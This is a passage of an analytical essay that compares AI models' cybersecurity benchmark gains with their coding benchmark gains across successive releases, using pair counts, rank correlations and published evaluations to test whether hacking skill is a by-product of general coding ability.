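| GPT-5 → GPT-5-Codex | No matched coding score |
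| GPT-5-Codex → GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Compaction for the newer model only |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max → GPT-5.2 Thinking → GPT-5.2-Codex | Unequal use of several context windows |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal coding test dropped |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | No matched coding score |
| Claude releases before Sonnet 4.5 | No matched cyber scores |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.7 | Coding gain reported without a matched score |
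| Opus 4.7 → Opus 4.8 | No coding score |
| Mythos Preview → Mythos 5 → Mythos 5.1 | No coding scores |
| Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | No matched scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro → 2.5 Pro | Number of CTF attempts not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 2.5 Deep Think | Coding test has only short problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3 Pro | New tools, and no coding score |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | Cyber verdict without a score |
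| Gemini 3.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash Cyber | No coding score |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | Cyber score comes from a different version |
| Gemini 4 Carbon → Neon | New test versions |
| GLM-5 → GLM-5.1 → GLM-5.2 | Conditions unknown, then no developer cyber score |
| Kimi K2.5 → Kimi K3 | No matched coding score |
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | Different tests |

Including the two pairs that came closest to qualifying would not change the overall result. Both scores rose from o1 to deep research, while Opus 4.7 improved at coding but its CyberGym score stayed flat. With both pairs added, the two series would move together in 8 of 15 pairs.

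### Counting the steps

Both scores rose in four of the 13 pairs, and both stayed flat in three. In another three pairs only the cyber score rose, and in the remaining three only the coding score rose. No pair shows one score rising while the other clearly fell, but this is weak evidence that the two move together, because no main score in the table clearly fell.

Cyber and coding scores agreed in seven of 13 pairs, only slightly more than the 6.5 expected by chance. Each rose in seven pairs and stayed flat in six. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both to rise in 7 × 7 / 13, or 3.77, pairs and both to stay flat in 6 × 6 / 13, or 2.77.

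Saturated tests distort this count, most obviously for Mythos Preview. Its Cybench score could not rise because Opus 4.6 had already reached 100%. Replacing the saturated tests with harder ones affects these pairs:

- **Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview:** CyberGym rose by 16.5 points and SWE-bench Pro by 24.4, so both scores now rise.
- **Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6:** CyberGym rose by 15.6 points and SWE-bench Pro by only 1.4, so the result is still a rise in cyber only.
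- **GPT-5.2-Codex → GPT-5.3-Codex:** OpenAI's CTF set was near its ceiling, but the number of Cyber Range scenarios passed rose from 8 to 12 of 15. This becomes a rise in cyber only.
- **GPT-5.3-Codex → GPT-5.4** and **GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5:** The Cyber Range gives the same verdicts as before.

| Result | Main tests | Without saturated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both rose | 4 | 5 |
| Both flat | 3 | 2 |
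| Only cyber rose | 3 | 4 |
| Only coding rose | 3 | 2 |
| Opposite directions | 0 | 0 |

The recount again gives seven agreements, compared with 6.7 expected by chance. Thirteen pairs are too few to rule out a moderate link, and they are not fully independent because several share a model, but a strong link should still have been visible.

The sizes of the changes can be compared for seven pairs. The OpenAI pairs are excluded because they either have no published cyber figure or have one that counts the best of 12 or 16 attempts. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the seven pairs by cyber change and by coding change, then measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

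| Releases | Cyber change | Rank | Coding change | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 → V3.1 | +4.5 | 1 | +10.2 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon → Carbon | +12.8 | 2 | +6.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | +15.6 | 3 | +1.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | +16.5 | 4 | +24.4 | 7 | 9 |
| R1 → R1-0528 | +18.8 | 5 | +19.2 | 6 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.5 | +19.0 | 6 | +3.7 | 2 | 16 |
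| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | +19.7 | 7 | +4.0 | 3 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 66. With n = 7 pairs, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 66 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 396 / 336 = −0.18

With seven pairs, a correlation would need to be at least about 0.79, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result also depends heavily on which scores and units are used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses Anthropic's later CyberGym score for Opus 4.6, about 74%, which reduces Mythos Preview's cyber gain to about nine points and changes the correlation to −0.50. The correlation is +0.07 if the original changes are measured in odds instead of percentage points. The data therefore show no relation between the sizes of the gains, but there are too few pairs to detect a modest one.

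### Why the levels correlate anyway

Over the longer period, the two series clearly rose together. Claude 2 resolved about 2% of the original SWE-bench in 2023, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the easier Verified set in 2026. Cybench scores rose from 17.5% to 100% in under two years. The UK's AISI, which has tracked cyber skills since 2023, says the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

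Any two series that rise over the same period will correlate, even if their steps are unrelated. Suppose a developer makes six releases after its first model, and the cyber score rises by ten points in the first, third and fifth, while the coding score rises by ten in the second, fourth and sixth.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber score | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
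| Coding score | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The levels of the two scores have an ordinary correlation of 0.88, although the scores never rise in the same release. Their changes from one release to the next have a correlation of −1. A chart of both scores against time would show only that the developer kept improving both, though it would look like strong evidence that one skill drives the other.

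### Many models under one method

Release dates also complicate studies that compare many models. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in its public collection and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. The categories included coding but not cybersecurity. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

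Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common factor using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation. One component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it, including SWE-bench Verified, had a positive weight. A much smaller second component separated out models that were good with tools but weaker at vision and maths, and the models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. None of the listed benchmarks is a cyber test, so the analysis doesn't show how much of the variation in hacking scores the general factor would explain.

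Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, similarly found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. The 39 models in the study date from 2019 to 2025, so progress over time could account for much of these correlations.

Epoch AI's study of Mythos Preview combines about fifteen cyber tests into a single index. It treats OpenAI's old and new CTF sets as separate tests so that the break in the series doesn't distort the index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, notes that Anthropic's index of general ability also rose above its trend with Mythos Preview. Cyber and general ability therefore jumped in the same release. Neither source gives a comparable index for coding alone.

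Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the organisation added cybersecurity tests to its collection in June, so a new analysis of the common factor could include them.

So far, CAISI's tests come closest to a fair comparison, because CAISI ran each model with similar simple agents. In its 2026 results, the rank correlation between CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, the private coding test, is 0.90 across seven models. Most of the seven came out within about five months of one another, so progress over time can't explain much of the correlation. However, one of the CTF scores is partly estimated, and the group mixes small, large, open and closed models, which makes a high correlation more likely.

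CAISI's 2025 results suggest that hacking also involves more than one skill. Across seven models, SWE-bench Verified had a rank correlation of 0.89 with CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, but only 0.56 with Cybench. CVE-Bench correlated slightly more with the coding test than with the other cyber test, Cybench (0.79), although much of this difference comes from one model, gpt-oss.

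### What the developers say

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They say its hacking skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements make it better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities. The word "explicitly" does not rule out security exercises included in the model's general coding training for other purposes.

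Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts that a research breakthrough or a larger training run was the main cause. Writing as an outsider, he suspects that Anthropic seriously trained the model on cyber tasks with reinforcement learning.

Google describes an influence in the other direction, from cybersecurity training to coding. In September 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* credited the models' coding and reasoning gains to several innovations, "including rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". The announcement does not quantify that training's contribution or compare the models with any trained without it.

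The scores fit Google's claim but can't confirm it. Zeeb (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, lists these results from Google's launch material:

| Test | Earlier model | Gemini 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long coding tasks) | 3.7 Flash: 65.3% | Flash: 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 3.7 Flash: 11.2% | Flash: 19.1% |
| Finding vulnerabilities in 20 languages | 3.7 Flash: 58.9% | Flash Cyber: 71.0% |
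| CyberGym, pass@1 | 3.5 Flash Cyber: 77.5% | Flash Cyber: 86.2% |

(Google's earlier 83.2% for 3.5 Flash Cyber allowed up to five calls per task.)

Google also says 3.8 Flash takes extra reasoning steps and calls its tools repeatedly on hard tasks. Zeeb cites an estimate that the model produces roughly 30% more text per task than its predecessor. The extra work could have raised the coding scores even if cyber training contributed nothing.

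OpenAI credited compaction for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's better results in both long coding tasks and cybersecurity. It has said less about what caused Astra's gains. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" in internal tests, but gives no scores and does not say that either advance caused the other.

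Developers also treat coding scores as evidence about hacking. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum includes SWE-bench Verified in a table of cyber benchmarks that its members cite. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. CAISI's results support using coding scores to tell models that are strong at hacking from weak ones, but the scores are a poor guide to whether the next release has improved at hacking.

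### Which explanation fits the table?

Whether coding scores rose barely predicted whether cyber scores did. In the count without saturated tests, cyber scores rose in five of the seven pairs where coding scores rose (71%) and in four of the six where coding scores stayed flat (67%). If hacking were a by-product of coding skill, cyber scores would have stayed flat in those six pairs.

Both SWE-bench and OpenAI's CTF set can miss real progress. This may partly explain why a link between the two series is hard to see, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

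A very large cyber gain does not prove special training either. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, under the same two-hour limit. If an attack has ten steps and the model must get all of them right, raising its success rate per step from about 66% to 84% would increase complete attacks tenfold. General improvement of the kind Anthropic describes could produce that rise in per-step success.

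**If developers trained hacking as a separate skill**, cyber scores could rise on their own, as they did in four pairs. Training a model on security work should also raise its cyber scores above its parent's. Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber found more flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine than ordinary 3.5 Flash did, which partly fits this prediction. The other models missed ten of those flaws, according to ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber incident response team. Anthropic also tried to hold back Opus 4.7's cyber skills, which suggests it thought it could at least partly separate hacking from software engineering.

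Fully separate skills would be unlikely to produce a rank correlation of 0.90 across models unless every leading developer worked hard on both. Epoch AI considers this a serious possibility. It uses "contingent" for the case where developers must invest in each skill separately, and "deep" for the case where one ability underlies them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case.

If a shared cause such as longer autonomous work were behind the gains in both series, cyber scores should rise along with scores on long coding tasks, while scores on short repairs might hardly change. Opus 4.6 fits this well, because it improved on Terminal-Bench and the cyber tests while its repair scores stayed flat. o3 and GPT-5.5 also fit, since OpenAI attributes their cyber gains partly to persistence and better use of long attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex fits less well, because it improved at long attacks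 but not at research and engineering problems.

Model size also looks like a shared cause. Both scores rose from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to the larger Opus 4.5, and again from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which Zvi describes as larger than the Opus models. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored about 20 points above Opus 4.6 on both CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench. Among OpenAI's models, o4-mini scored below o3 on both kinds of test, and GPT-5.4 mini scored below GPT-5.4 on both. Where only one score rose between two models, the cause mostly looks like a change in training or tooling, although OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models.

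Both skills may draw on a shared general ability, with developers' training choices pushing one or the other ahead in particular releases. That explanation fits the table better than treating cyber skill as a pure by-product or a fully separate skill. Anthropic could test this with models it already has. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger. A large gain between those two versions on a private coding test such as PortBench would support Anthropic's account, while little change would make Beren's suspicion more plausible.
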